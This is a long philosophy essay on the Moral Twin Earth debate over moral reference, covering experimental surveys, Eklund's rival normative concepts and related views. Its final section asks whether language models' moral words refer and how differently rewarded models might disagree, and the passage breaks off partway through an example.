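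Dowell's distinction is convincing, but it leaves some of the evidence against Boyd intact. Readers who say that Ruth and Otto disagree are applying an English word they know, "disagree", to a case described in English, just as Putnam's readers apply "water". Their reaction could be good evidence about what counts as disagreement even if it is poor evidence about what Otto means. Dowell would say that disagreement about what is true requires the speakers to mean the same thing, which readers can't judge. So to draw a conclusion about reference from the reaction, Horgan and Timmons also need to claim that people who disagree must be contradicting each other.

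Other arguments against Boyd involve only English. The revived open question argument concerns whether Ruth, using her own word, must call an act good once she learns that it has the property regulating "good". Sinhababu's astronaut also doesn't have to interpret anyone else's language when he wonders whether it is right to push a man to his death. If Intensionalism is true, our judgements about such cases are the kind that count as evidence.

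Dowell's answer would have to be that Intensionalism is probably false too. A blind child may recognize water by its feel and taste and know it only from bathtubs and sippy cups, while a sighted child knows it from living by the sea. Neither child's method would work everywhere, but they can talk to each other about water. Dowell recommends Ruth Millikan's theory to naturalists. On that theory, a word stays in a language because using it serves speakers and hearers, and it refers to whatever must be present for it to serve them in the way that has kept it in use. In Millikan's simplest example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers take cover. The splash means danger, even though most splashes are false alarms, because taking cover is useful only when there is danger.

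Millikan agrees with Putnam that "water" referred to H2O and not XYZ in 1750, but she thinks this is because H2O had kept people's uses of the word in agreement. On her view, nobody's reaction to a story about XYZ matters. A naturalist who treats "good" the same way can disregard our reactions to the astronaut as well as to the twins, since a person's way of recognizing good acts on Earth may mislead her about imaginary places.

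This defence also deprives naturalists of evidence, because if reactions to Twin Earth don't count, they can't support a causal theory of "water" either. The loss matters less to Boyd than to most naturalists, because he argues mainly from the success of science. But he would still have to show that "good" has stayed in use because of a natural property it describes, and not because it helps people decide what to do together. Dowell acknowledges that Millikan herself doesn't treat moral words as ordinary descriptive ones.

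Jorn Sonderholm's "Unreliable Intuitions" (2013) is less sweeping. He tries to debunk this one reaction, by explaining it in a way that a follower of Boyd can accept, without denying that reactions to such stories ever count. A debunking explanation has to make it likely that people would react as they do even if they were wrong. One such explanation is that everybody's moral opponents have so far been human beings. If Boyd is right that one property regulates moral talk all over the Earth, people have always been correct to assume that their opponents were talking about the same thing as they were, and they might assume it about Otto out of habit.

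In their 2015 reply, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuition about the twins by inference to the best explanation. The comparison with "water" is evidence against explaining the intuition by habit. People have only ever discussed water with others who drink H2O, yet philosophers have supposed that readers of Putnam's story judge that his twins mean something different by "water". A debunker has to explain why the habit is so much harder to break in ethics, which is easier if readers don't react to Putnam's story in this way.

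### What people say about "water"

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave 600 people recruited online a story about gold, tigers or water, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. In one version of the water story, a liquid on Twin Earth looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure. Participants could say that it was water, that it was not water, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly water at all.

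Of those who read this version, 25% gave Putnam's answer, that the liquid is not water, 21% said that it was water, and 54% chose the answer with two senses. Tobia and colleagues had a check on whether people chose the more complicated answer merely because it sounded careful. When the liquid neither looked like water nor was drinkable, only 15% chose the answer with two senses, and 81% said simply that it wasn't water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the complicated answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all three kinds of thing, those who read about the lookalikes gave the yes half an average of 4.7 and the no half 4.4, so on average they slightly agreed with both.

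These results weaken the contrast that Horgan and Timmons rely on. If "water" has a sense in which it applies to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, then in that sense Oscar and his double are talking about the same thing, and their dispute isn't as plainly verbal as philosophers have assumed. But 79% of participants chose an answer that implies XYZ isn't water in at least one sense. Horgan and Timmons could say that they meant this sense, and that "good" has no corresponding sense in which it refers to whatever regulates its use. Tobia and colleagues did not ask about "good" or about disagreement, so their experiments can't settle whether "good" has such a sense.

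Some of the division may come from how researchers ask their questions. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2022) asked people whether statements made on Twin Earth in the eighteenth century were true. In pilot studies, some people seemed to think a statement was true if the speaker believed it, and others seemed to judge whether it would be true if made here and now. So they trained participants to avoid both confusions before testing 200 native English speakers on "water" and 200 on "salt". They found that judgements of the kind Kripke and Putnam expected were more widespread than earlier studies had suggested.

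Koch and Wiegmann also found that people think "water" can change its reference when speakers keep applying it to a new liquid, even if the speakers never intend the change. This supports Boghossian's assumption that Peter's word comes to refer to XYZ after he has lived on Twin Earth for a while. Koch and Wiegmann did not ask participants whether "ought" would change in the same way for Simon.

*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recommends testing theories of reference against how people use a word, preferably by prompting them to produce it, rather than against their opinions about what it refers to. Its experiments suggest that the reference of a biological term has both descriptive and causal elements. Participants also contradicted one another and themselves, which the paper attributes to poor command of the term. It concludes that no single theory fits all natural-kind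 terms, and that some may be ambiguous. If so, even if Horgan and Timmons showed that "good" doesn't work like "water", a naturalist could still look for another kind term that it does resemble.

### What people say about Moral Twin Earth

John Park, a philosopher at Sacramento State, surveyed people about Horgan and Timmons's own case and reported the results in a 2018 blog post, *Moral Twin Earth*. He simplified the story to a tenth-grade reading level and asked whether the speakers from the two planets were using their moral terms to talk about the same thing or different things. The participants were philosophers with doctorates and members of the public in the United States and Singapore with at least a high school diploma.

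| Group | Participants | Same thing | Different things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 116 | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| Singapore | 102 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Philosophers | 53 | 40% | 41% | 19% |

Horgan and Timmons thought it much more natural to say that the twins mean the same thing. Most of Park's lay participants gave the opposite answer, which is the one a causal theory implies. By the usual formula, the margin of error is about eight percentage points for the Americans and nine for the Singaporeans, so most people like those he recruited would probably give that answer too. Among the 53 philosophers, the two answers got 40% and 41%, or about 21 and 22 people, and the margin of error is about thirteen points, which is far too wide to tell which way the profession leans.

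Park classifies "different things" as an externalist answer, on which reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, and "same thing" as an internalist one. But an externalist can think that the twins are talking about the same thing, as magnetists do. People may also have answered "different things" for other reasons. In the story, different properties influence moral talk on the two planets, and somebody could easily take this to mean that the moral talk is about different properties. She would then be repeating a stipulation rather than showing how she understands "good".

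Park thinks most participants must have understood the story because it was so readable, but Koch and Wiegmann's pilot studies suggest that people can follow a story and still misread the question about it. Park's post also doesn't report a question about "water", so his figures don't show whether the same people would treat the two words differently, as Horgan and Timmons say competent speakers do. If someone thinks that Oscar and his double are talking about different things, and then says the same about Ruth and Otto, her answers are direct evidence against Horgan and Timmons. Her answer about the twins is much weaker evidence if she gives it because she thinks the same about most arguments between strangers.

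It is also disputed whether quick answers are the right kind of evidence. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a 2019 review, reports the objection that only some intuitions bear on the analysis of moral concepts. According to these critics, the intuitions must come from reflection, concern meaning rather than what a remark merely suggests, and belong to people who have mastered the concept. Park's philosophers presumably come closest to meeting these requirements, but they are the group that gave no clear answer.

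In *The Psychological Basis of Moral Judgments*, Park (2022) draws on cross-cultural experiments to argue that what moral concepts refer to varies across times, contexts and groups, and he defends moral relativism on this basis. He takes semantic intuitions seriously partly because an earlier study found that people's judgements about reference match the way they use words. He infers that different theories of reference may be true of different people, even within one culture.

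This proposal reproduces the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose two Americans argue about the surgeon, one from Park's 70% and the other from his 28%. If "good" gets its reference in different ways for each of them, it may refer to different properties, and they may be talking past each other without knowing it. Few people would accept that they might be talking past a neighbour merely because the neighbour had answered a question about an imaginary planet differently.

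### Disagreement when both sides could be right

A commenter on Park's post suggested that people might inconsistently think both that the twins really disagree and that they are talking about different things. Park replied that, according to several studies, most people don't see genuine disagreement in moral disputes across cultures, because they think both sides can be correct. One of those studies, *Folk Moral Relativism* by Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, reports six experiments. Participants tended to say that one side must be wrong when both came from their own culture, but less so the more the cultures differed.

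But someone who thinks that both sides can be right may still think that they disagree. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe criticize philosophers, including Horgan and Timmons, for inferring from a moral disagreement that the two claims can't both be true. Khoo and Knobe tested whether ordinary people make this connection. In their story, a man called Dylan tries out an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. Somebody says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim, who is listening, says that he did. Depending on the version, the first speaker is a classmate, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial.

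In one experiment with 521 people, some rated how far they agreed that the two speakers disagree, and others rated how far they agreed that at least one of the speakers must be incorrect. The scale ran from 1 to 7, and the averages were:

| Person who sees nothing wrong in the stabbing | The two speakers disagree | At least one must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Member of an Amazonian tribe | 5.8 | 4.7 |
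| Extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |

In an earlier experiment with 248 people, Khoo and Knobe asked whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the other speaker's claim by saying "No". When the other speaker was an extraterrestrial, the average rating was 5.4, compared with 3.8 for the statement that one of the two must be incorrect. Khoo and Knobe conclude that people recognize moral disagreements in which neither side has to be wrong. They suggest that two speakers disagree when they make incompatible proposals about what everyone in the conversation should accept, as when one friend proposes coffee and another proposes beer.

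They also considered whether participants took "incorrect" to mean something like "unjustified". Sarkissian and colleagues had already found that people call a false claim incorrect even when the speaker had good reason to make it, so this explanation seems unlikely.

But each participant answered only one of the two questions, so no one is on record as giving both answers, although the gap between the averages makes it likely that many would. The average of 4.2 also doesn't mean that people were neutral, since the answers varied widely and some participants probably agreed strongly while others disagreed strongly. In a third experiment, with 299 people, an extraterrestrial claimed that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter and Jim denied it. The average for "at least one must be incorrect" was only 5.2, even though one of them obviously was. The comparable score for the stabbing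 was 3.7, which is substantially lower, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with the maximum score of 7 would suggest.

Khoo and Knobe's experiments don't show what people would say about Ruth and Otto. The participants weren't told which properties regulated anyone's moral words, and the study that Khoo and Knobe's materials follow described extraterrestrials with minds radically unlike ours, whereas Otto's people differ from us only a little in temperament. The experiments do bear on the step from "Ruth and Otto really disagree" to "their words refer to the same property". If people think that two sides can disagree and both be right, readers' sense that the twins disagree doesn't show that at least one twin is mistaken, which Horgan and Timmons need it to show.

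Other surveys suggest that doubts about a single moral truth aren't confined to stories about distant peoples. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) report that most participants in their study denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* (2021) cites earlier research in which people were more inclined to believe in such truths when an issue was extreme, such as rape or genocide. Pölzler and Wright warn, however, that many older studies drew mainly on American students, used unrealistic or humorous examples, and probably didn't measure only beliefs about objective moral truth.

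Khoo and Knobe give an example of how an answer can mislead about meaning. One person says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second", and somebody in another place says that the speed of light there is not. Most people's beliefs about physics would lead them to say that one speaker must be wrong, although "here" refers to a different place for each. Similarly, a participant may say that Jim and the extraterrestrial could both be right because of a theory she holds about morality, perhaps one she picked up in school, and not because of how she understands "wrong". A realist can accept the survey results and say that the participants are mistaken about morality.

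The divided results do most harm to Horgan and Timmons, because their argument begins with the reaction. They don't need everyone to share it, since some people misunderstand any story, but they do need competent speakers who understand the case to tend that way. Park's philosophers are evenly split, so Horgan and Timmons can't easily appeal to people who have thought about it carefully. They could fairly say that Park's question about "talking about the same thing" is more theoretical than whether Ruth and Otto disagree, and Khoo and Knobe's participants readily said that speakers from very different backgrounds disagree. But the participants who were instead asked whether one of the speakers had to be wrong were much less sure.

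A follower of Boyd should be wary of relying on Park's majority. In Sarkissian's and Khoo and Knobe's experiments, people's confidence that one side must be wrong already drops when the speakers are an American and a member of an Amazonian tribe. Boyd thinks that human cultures share a moral subject and that such disputes usually have a right answer. If he counts Park's majority as evidence that "good" can refer to different properties on different planets, he should also count similar people's answers that suggest it may do so on Earth. He can agree with Dowell that none of these reactions counts, but then he can't use Park's majority either.

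## Whether one set of moral concepts is privileged if rival sets are possible

Horgan and Timmons think it is absurd to say that Ruth and Otto refer to different properties. Matti Eklund supposes that they do, and asks what a realist should say next. If C regulates Ruth's word and D regulates Otto's, and both speakers know all the facts about the surgeon, then each speaks truly. But the surgeon will either kill the healthy man or spare him, and it is natural to ask whose word should decide which.

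Golub notes that this problem doesn't depend on anyone's intuition that the twins disagree, so naturalists can't escape it by explaining the intuition away. It also arises not just for Boyd but for any realist, naturalist or not, whose theory allows two words to have the same normative role and different referents. Boyd's reply about the divine right of kings doesn't help him because, as Eklund (2012) points out in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, it concerns what regulated moral talk on Earth, and Eklund needs only the possibility of a community with a rival word.

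### Asking which concepts to use

Eklund's rival community uses "good", "right" and "ought" in the same practical way we do but applies them to different things. He means the "ought" people use after weighing everything up, not a specifically moral one. He marks the other community's word with an asterisk.

Suppose that a deontological theory is true of what people ought to do, and a consequentialist theory is true of what they ought* to do. The other community is about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them that they ought not to do it. They agree, but say that they ought* to. We say that what they ought* to do isn't what they really ought to do. They agree again, and add that what we ought to do isn't what we really ought* to do. Everything they say is true, and they sacrifice the child. Eklund thinks we may still feel that they have missed something and are tragically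 mistaken. We may also start to worry that the tragic mistake is ours, since we refuse to do what would make people happiest.

It is hard to say what either side could be mistaken about. If we ask which acts are really right, the answer is trivial, because the right acts are the ones that our word "right" applies to. If we ask which concept we ought to use, then presumably we ought to use "ought", but it is equally true that we ought* to use "ought*". Appealing to reasons doesn't help either, since the other community has reasons* to go on as it does. Ruth and Otto have no neutral way to judge between their vocabularies, because any word they used to do so would belong to one vocabulary or the other.

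One set of concepts might be privileged in a way that doesn't presuppose either vocabulary, but Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, doubts that the word "privileged" has any content here. If it is a normative word, meaning something like "the one we ought to use", then the other community's concepts are privileged*, in that community's counterpart of the word, and nobody has made any progress. If it is a descriptive word, it seems to change the subject. If "privileged" meant "simpler to state", for example, Ruth could admit that Otto's concept is simpler and still see no reason to let it decide whether a man dies. Otto's people could also propose some other descriptive feature as the one that counts, and Ruth could object only by saying that they ought to care about hers.

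A realist might reply that there is a further question about which concepts are the right ones, although nobody can put it into words. Eklund mentions this possibility for completeness and calls it rather desperate. The alternative is that no question remains once we know what people ought to do and what they ought* to do. He thinks this may be true, but that it makes normative questions less important.

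### Realists who should worry and realists who needn't

Whether this should worry a realist depends on what she wants from realism. A "mere realist", in Eklund's terms, holds that some normative claims are true and that their truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. She can accept all of this, because facts about what people ought* to do are as objective as facts about what they ought to do. An "ardent realist" wants reality itself to favour some ways of acting over others. Eklund admits that this is a metaphor, but many people who call themselves realists seem to want something like it.

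McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, illustrates how much the two positions differ by imagining an oracle who tells a realist that there are objective normative facts, that she has excellent access to them, and that almost all of her normative beliefs are true. She would probably feel she had nothing left to worry about. But the oracle could truthfully tell Otto the same about his beliefs, in his sense of "normative". McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

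Boyd can probably accept rival sets of moral concepts. He already accepts that a rational being of another kind might know every moral fact and be unmoved. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) quotes him as saying that if different communities had different moral subjects, each subject would still be independent of people's theories and beliefs. So Boyd could describe Otto's people as investigating something real that isn't goodness. But he would have to admit that they could sacrifice a child without making a mistake by the standards of their own inquiry, and a realism that allows this is hard to find satisfying.

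Shamik Dasgupta draws a more radical conclusion. He invents a rival to "right" called "kwight". Suppose that killing the healthy man would be right, while sparing him would be kwight. A normative joint would be a division in reality that made "right" the correct concept to live by and "kwight" an incorrect one, much as the real resemblance among green things favours "green" over "grue". Dasgupta thinks there are no such joints, so we have to choose which concept to use, and no choice is correct. His example comes from a 2020 draft about the ethics of AI, where he argues that questions in that field have no right answers because they depend on this choice. He has since extended the conclusion to every question about what to do, who to be or what to value.

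Dasgupta's conclusion is less secure than it looks. By Ruth's standards there is a correct choice, since she ought to use "ought". He must mean that nothing outside her standards and Otto's privileges one set of concepts over the other. But if Eklund is right that nobody has clearly explained what this kind of privilege is, then it isn't clear what Ruth loses without it. Her reasons for saving the five patients are the same as before.

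Many people will still feel uneasy. *Against SCHMOUGHT*, a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, calls this feeling "normative vertigo" and illustrates it with two stories about a hero. In one, she has just stopped Evil Genius from destroying the world and tells him that he ought to give up trying. He agrees, but adds that he "schmought" to keep trying, which is the concept criminal masterminds use. She is sure that she did the right thing, but wonders whether anything in reality privileges her concept over his.

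In the other story, she receives a Christmas bonus and thinks she ought to give it to people who need it more. Then it occurs to her that there is a standard of what she "ought-lite" to do. It forbids killing people needlessly and even requires rich people to give to charity, but it lets her keep the bonus. She has always cared about doing what she ought to do, but the two standards are so alike that she no longer sees why she should be so attached to hers. This can be unsettling even to someone with no view about whether reality favors one standard over another. A rival standard that is almost the same as our own is a more tempting excuse than one that recommends destroying the world.

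### Refusing the rival concept

*Against SCHMOUGHT* offers a cure for the hero's vertigo. It argues that anyone who uses a concept like "ought" would be irrational to accept that it has a rival of this kind. Suppose the hero is wondering about a friend who might adopt a puppy:

1. Anyone who uses "ought" competently is committed to approving of what someone does if and only if that person ought to do it.
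2. "Ought*" has the same normative role, so anyone who uses it competently is committed to approving of what someone does if and only if that person ought* to do it.
3. Suppose the hero believes that her friend ought to adopt the puppy, and denies that her friend ought* to.
4. Then she is committed both to approving of the adoption and to refraining from approving of it.
5. It is irrational to have both commitments.

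So if she accepts that her friend ought to adopt the puppy, she has to accept that her friend ought* to adopt it. The same holds for every other act, so she must think the two words apply to exactly the same acts. The paper compares her to someone who is given a list of acts and told to tick every act he approves of and to circle every act he approves of. If he ticks the puppy's adoption but doesn't circle it, he has misunderstood the instructions or his thinking has gone badly wrong.

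This shows that nobody can guide their actions by both words at once. But to reach step 4 the hero has to use "ought*" herself, and people can describe someone's concept without using it. An atheist can accurately report which foods a religion counts as unclean without being committed to avoiding them. Likewise, if Boyd is right, Ruth can find out that D regulates Otto's word and that killing the man would lack D. She can then infer that Otto's denial is true and still approve of the killing.

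The paper replies that saying whether a concept applies to something is never neutral, because it amounts to using the concept or endorsing its use. A follower of Boyd has no reason to accept this, so the argument works better as an objection to Boyd's theory than as a defence of it. Otto can also use the argument to conclude that Ruth's word must apply to exactly the same acts as his.

A reader who has learned Eklund's trick will ask whether it is also "schmational" to reject rival concepts. *Against SCHMOUGHT* recommends that the hero refuse this word too, since she already thought that rationality matters and nobody has given her a reason to take up a replacement. This seems like fair advice. It helps in the Christmas bonus case, where she only wanted to know whether it made sense to keep her commitments, but it doesn't tell an ardent realist why reality should favor her concepts.

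### Properties with authority

McPherson thinks that ardent realists can break the symmetry even if rival concepts are possible. He first distinguishes norms that have real authority over what people do from norms that merely set a standard. It is not odd for norms of the second kind to conflict. A move can be legal in chess and illegal in crazyhouse, a chess variant, and etiquette can forbid a winning chess move because it would humiliate the opponent. But McPherson says it makes no sense to suppose that one norm with real authority requires an act and another forbids it.

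He then proposes that reality favours an act if the act has an authoritative property that counts in its favour, no competing act has one, and no authoritative property counts against it. On this proposal, if C has authority and D doesn't, reality favours killing the healthy man, whatever Otto's people call good.

Eklund would probably object that Otto's people can say that D has authority*, and ask what is so special about authority. McPherson answers that an authoritative property just is one that is objectively special in this way. So anyone who insists that nothing distinguishes authority from authority* is denying that any property has authority. Realists have always had to argue against this nihilism, and rival concepts add nothing to it.

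*Against SCHMOUGHT* argues that this is unsatisfactory. If the realist may stipulate that only Ruth's property is "really normative", then Evil Genius may stipulate that only his is "really schnormative", and the worry returns. But McPherson has a point that these stipulations needn't be on a par. We can invent a word "similar*" that applies to any two grue things, but most of us still think green things are more alike than grue ones. If we can legitimately believe in real similarity despite the invented word, an ardent realist can ask why real authority should be different. Dasgupta would reject this defence, because he thinks the world has no ready-made categories in metaphysics either.

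The naturalist still has to say what authority is. C and D are both natural properties, so some further natural fact would have to give authority to one and not the other. McPherson says realists can believe in authoritative properties without knowing their nature. But a naturalist who says this gives up the advantage naturalism was supposed to have, which was to explain moral facts in terms of things we already understand. *Against SCHMOUGHT* reports a similar difficulty that Dasgupta has raised for non-naturalists. He asks why, even if reality contains a special non-natural property, we should respect that property rather than any other.

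McPherson also denies that ruling out rival concepts would give ardent realists what they want. A word could follow the rules for "and" until the year 2100 and the rules for "or" afterwards. Its rules would settle what it means, so no other word could have the same role and a different meaning. But nobody thinks reality favours using it. Similarly, the theories on which role fixes reference may guarantee that Ruth and Otto are talking about the same property without showing that the property has any authority. Those theories still face Eklund's worry about words with slightly different roles. He calls it the "embarrassment of riches" and extends it to peoples whose whole system of normative concepts doesn't match ours word for word.

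### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

Timothy Williamson defends realism in *Good as Usual* (2025) without claiming special authority for any one set of moral concepts. As Clarke-Doane reports his view, properties are plentiful, so evaluative predicates correspond to properties just as other predicates do, and we know many of the truths about them. Sharon Street had argued against Cornell realists such as Boyd that if two communities' evaluative words picked out different properties, no standard independent of their attitudes would settle whose sense of "good" was better. Williamson answers that both communities could still state mind-independent truths. All that depends on them is which property they use the word for, as with every word. He adds that they could still argue about whose distinction is more natural.

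Clarke-Doane agrees with nearly all of this and thinks it shows how little realism delivers. He imagines two communities that know everything about both properties. They don't disagree about any fact, but if one would kill the healthy man and the other would spare him, they are as much at odds as if they disagreed about whether he ought to die. A reference magnet that guaranteed both communities' words referred to the same property wouldn't help either. A person deciding whether to kill someone isn't trying to find out what her words refer to, so even an expert who knew everything about reference couldn't tell her what to do.

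Clarke-Doane considers several answers on Williamson's behalf. One is that people should follow the more natural property, the one that marks the deeper division in nature. He replies with an example of Eklund's about the word "tasty". Suppose that everything one community calls tasty contains a certain chemical element, while the things another community calls tasty have nothing chemical in common. The first community's word picks out the more natural property, but nobody would infer that the first community has better taste in food. The example is persuasive, and it should worry anyone who hopes that magnetism will settle what to do as well as what "ought" refers to.

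A realist could instead deny that rival properties exist. Clarke-Doane doubts that this fits Williamson's generous view of properties, and he thinks we could still wonder whether to be guided by the one normative property there is. But if that question arises even when "ought" has no rival, rivals don't create it, and he seems only to have restated the old doubt about whether any fact can settle what to do.

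A realist could also say that knowing what one ought to do just *is* having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma. If settling is a factual relation, there is a rival relation, settling*, and we can ask which of the two to care about. If it isn't, a commitment or an intention ends our deliberation, as non-cognitivists have always said.

For someone who has only one all-things-considered "ought", the realist's answer is plausible, because a person who has decided that she ought to spare the man doesn't usually then wonder whether to spare him. Clarke-Doane's question arises only for someone who knows both sets of facts and is undecided between them, like his visitor to Moral Twin Earth. But if she isn't yet guided by either "ought" or "ought*", she arguably hasn't adopted either concept. She only knows that killing the man would have C and lack D, and she is asking the ordinary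 question of what she ought to do given that.

This reply is awkward for Boyd, because on his theory the visitor, like Sinhababu's astronaut, could answer her question by finding out which planet she comes from.

Clarke-Doane goes further and doubts that anyone needs normative knowledge to decide what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, I have to know that he is drowning, that he will die without help and that I can reach him, but I don't have to know that helping him would be good. Bernard Williams said that a person who checks this sort of thing has "one thought too many". If Clarke-Doane is right, it may not matter much in practice whether normative realism is true. But the drowning child is an easy case, and people do stop to ask what would be right when they are torn, as most of us would be about the surgeon.

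### Whether expressivists do better

This might seem to favour Horgan and Timmons, who hold that moral beliefs don't describe the world. Golub defends a related view, which he calls quasi-naturalism. He thinks that calling an act wrong expresses both disapproval of acts with a certain natural property and the belief that this act has it. A utilitarian disapproves of acts that fail to maximize happiness and an egoist of acts that harm the agent's interests, but on Golub's view both use the same concept, because their words have the same normative role. He concludes that two peoples whose words share a normative role must share a concept.

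A shared concept can still refer to different things in different places, as "rude" can. For words with real authority, such as "wrong", Golub relies on a deflationary view of reference, on which asking what "wrong" refers to is just another way of asking which acts are wrong. This is a moral question, and moral argument may show that the same acts are wrong for everyone. If it shows that utilitarianism is true, "wrong" refers to failing to maximize happiness on Otto's planet too, and Otto is mistaken about the surgeon.

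Eklund asks what would make Ruth's claims true and Otto's false. It could be the world or the role of the word, but a realist could appeal to either. The more detailed the role has to be, the more natural it is to wonder about people whose words have a slightly different role. Golub's account of "ought" also relies on an acceptable standard for practical reasoning, and Eklund sees no reason why "acceptable" shouldn't have a rival as well.

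Expressivists also have a quick argument that the rival concept isn't really a rival. Many of them think that to call a claim true is only to repeat it. If "one ought* to spare him" expresses approval of sparing him, then Ruth will call it true only if she approves of sparing him, in which case she will also think that he ought to be spared. So from her point of view, what people ought to do can't differ from what they ought* to do. Eklund accepts this for the sake of argument but thinks it is useless to an ardent realist, because it follows only from Ruth's using both words to express the same approval.

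He is right about that, but the move does change the problem. On Boyd's theory, Ruth has to admit that Otto speaks truly. On this theory she doesn't, because calling his verdict true would mean sharing it. Each thinks the other is wrong, which is how the dispute first appeared. Golub concedes that Otto's people may be able to argue for their verdicts as well as Ruth's people can for hers. He regards this as the familiar problem of moral disagreement, which every realist faces, rather than as Eklund's problem.

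Expressivists can also explain why a question seems to remain after Ruth and Otto have agreed on all the facts about C and D. On a view Eklund attributes to Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg, the remaining question is what to do, and its answer is a decision rather than a belief. Like Merli's proposal about the last "ought" before action, this view can be combined with realism about other normative claims. Eklund notes that "what to do" may just mean "what one ought to do", in which case it too will have a rival. If it means something else, the view explains the remaining question but doesn't make any decision the correct one.

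Horgan and Timmons can accept this more easily than an ardent realist can, since they never claimed that reality privileges one set of moral concepts. They can say that Ruth is for the killing, that Otto is against it, and that each can sincerely argue that the other is mistaken. But an expressivist who wants Ruth to be right in a way that Otto couldn't equally claim for himself has the same difficulty as the ardent realist.

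## What the argument implies for AI models trained differently

Horgan and Timmons had to imagine a second planet because no two human communities clearly fit their description. AI developers can build a closer match. A language model learns to continue text from an enormous number of examples, and developers usually train it further by rewarding some responses over others. They could reward one copy for moral verdicts that track C and another for verdicts that track D. Both copies would use "right" and "wrong" in fluent English, but they would give opposite verdicts on the surgeon. Whether those verdicts would amount to a disagreement depends partly on whether these words refer to anything when a model produces them, and on how they come to refer.

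### Where a model's words could get their reference

The obvious reason to doubt that a language model's words refer to anything is that it has learned only from text, and has never drunk water or suffered an injustice. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer this doubt with Kripke and Putnam's view of reference. They imagine that ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, texts a friend the same sentence, which he has just read in a one-sentence article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, because he got the name from people who used it for Peano.

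The text that a model learns from resembles Luke's article more than the ants' trail, because people wrote it and used "Peano" to refer to Peano. The word has that history whether or not the model has access to it. So if a model belongs to the community that uses the name, its "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. Perhaps a speaker has to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as others do. Children meet this condition without thinking about speech communities, and ants don't meet it, but it is much harder to tell whether language models do. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano, so isolation from the world can't rule a model out.

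Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names and words like "water" and "elm", not moral words. If "wrong" gets its reference as Boyd thinks, a model that belongs to our community presumably inherits that reference too, so its "wrong" refers to whatever regulates the word among English speakers. They note in a footnote that a model's text comes from many communities, so the model may belong to all of them, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. For "water" this hardly matters. But if "wrong" refers to different properties in sermons, law reports and defences of slavery, the word as used by a model that learned from all of them might at best partially denote each property.

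Models seem to pick up many moral distinctions from text alone. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) studied base models, which are trained only to predict text. Their algorithm uses no human labels and looks for the set of moral labels that fits together best according to the model's own predictions. On two standard collections of moral judgements, this method did better than asking either base models or chatbots directly. Training a model on the resulting labels worked at least as well as training it on human labels. A developer who rewards a model for tracking D therefore starts with a word that the model can already apply much as English speakers do.

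It is unclear whether the reward changes what a model's moral word refers to or only which acts the model applies it to. In Boghossian's example, Peter moves to Twin Earth without noticing, and his word "water" eventually refers to XYZ. A causal theorist who accepts this has to say how much retraining would change what the model's word refers to.

Training can settle what some AI systems' outputs are about. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) tells the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank answers that programmers trained the system on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same network might have sorted people by their politics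 or favourite films, and the number 550 alone would not reveal the difference.

Cappelen and Dever suggest in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) that a language model could likewise use our words to express contents of its own. GPT-3, an early model, learned from a web archive, Common Crawl, and the way the archive extracts and stores text may help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". They offer this as a possibility and accept that not every story of this kind is credible. For example, someone who says that a pet rock means "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals lie has given no reason to think that crystals could give anything a meaning.

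A reward is a much better candidate than quartz crystals because it explains why the model's verdicts fall on some acts and not others, and it supplies a standard by which a verdict can be correct. Cappelen and Dever add that different kinds of words, such as names and moral terms, may get their contents in different ways. So a model might inherit the reference of "Peano" from its training text even if its reward fixes the reference of its "wrong".

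They also explain why this matters for safety. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Developers can't give this rule to a model that has no concept of harm just by typing the sentence. They could look for the model's closest concept and check whether facts about human flourishing determine what falls under it. Or they could adopt the model's concept by deferring to its use of the word. Deferring makes sense for a disease that only a machine can detect, but it would be a disaster for "harm", because developers who count as harmful only what the model classifies as harmful have lost the means of noticing that it is hurting people.

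### Two models and a hundred acts

Suppose a developer trains two copies of one language model. She rewards the C-model for calling an act "right" exactly when it has C, and the D-model for doing so exactly when it has D. Both learn this perfectly. Suppose she then shows them the same 100 acts, and they agree on 85, calling 60 right and 25 not right. Of the other 15, the C-model alone calls 10 right, including the surgeon's killing of the healthy man, and the D-model alone calls 5 right, such as keeping a promise when breaking it would make people slightly happier overall.

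How many mistakes the two models have made depends on what "right" refers to. Let G again be a third property, and suppose it matches the C-model's verdicts on 6 of the 15 disputed acts, the D-model's on the other 9, and neither model's on 4 of the acts they agree about.

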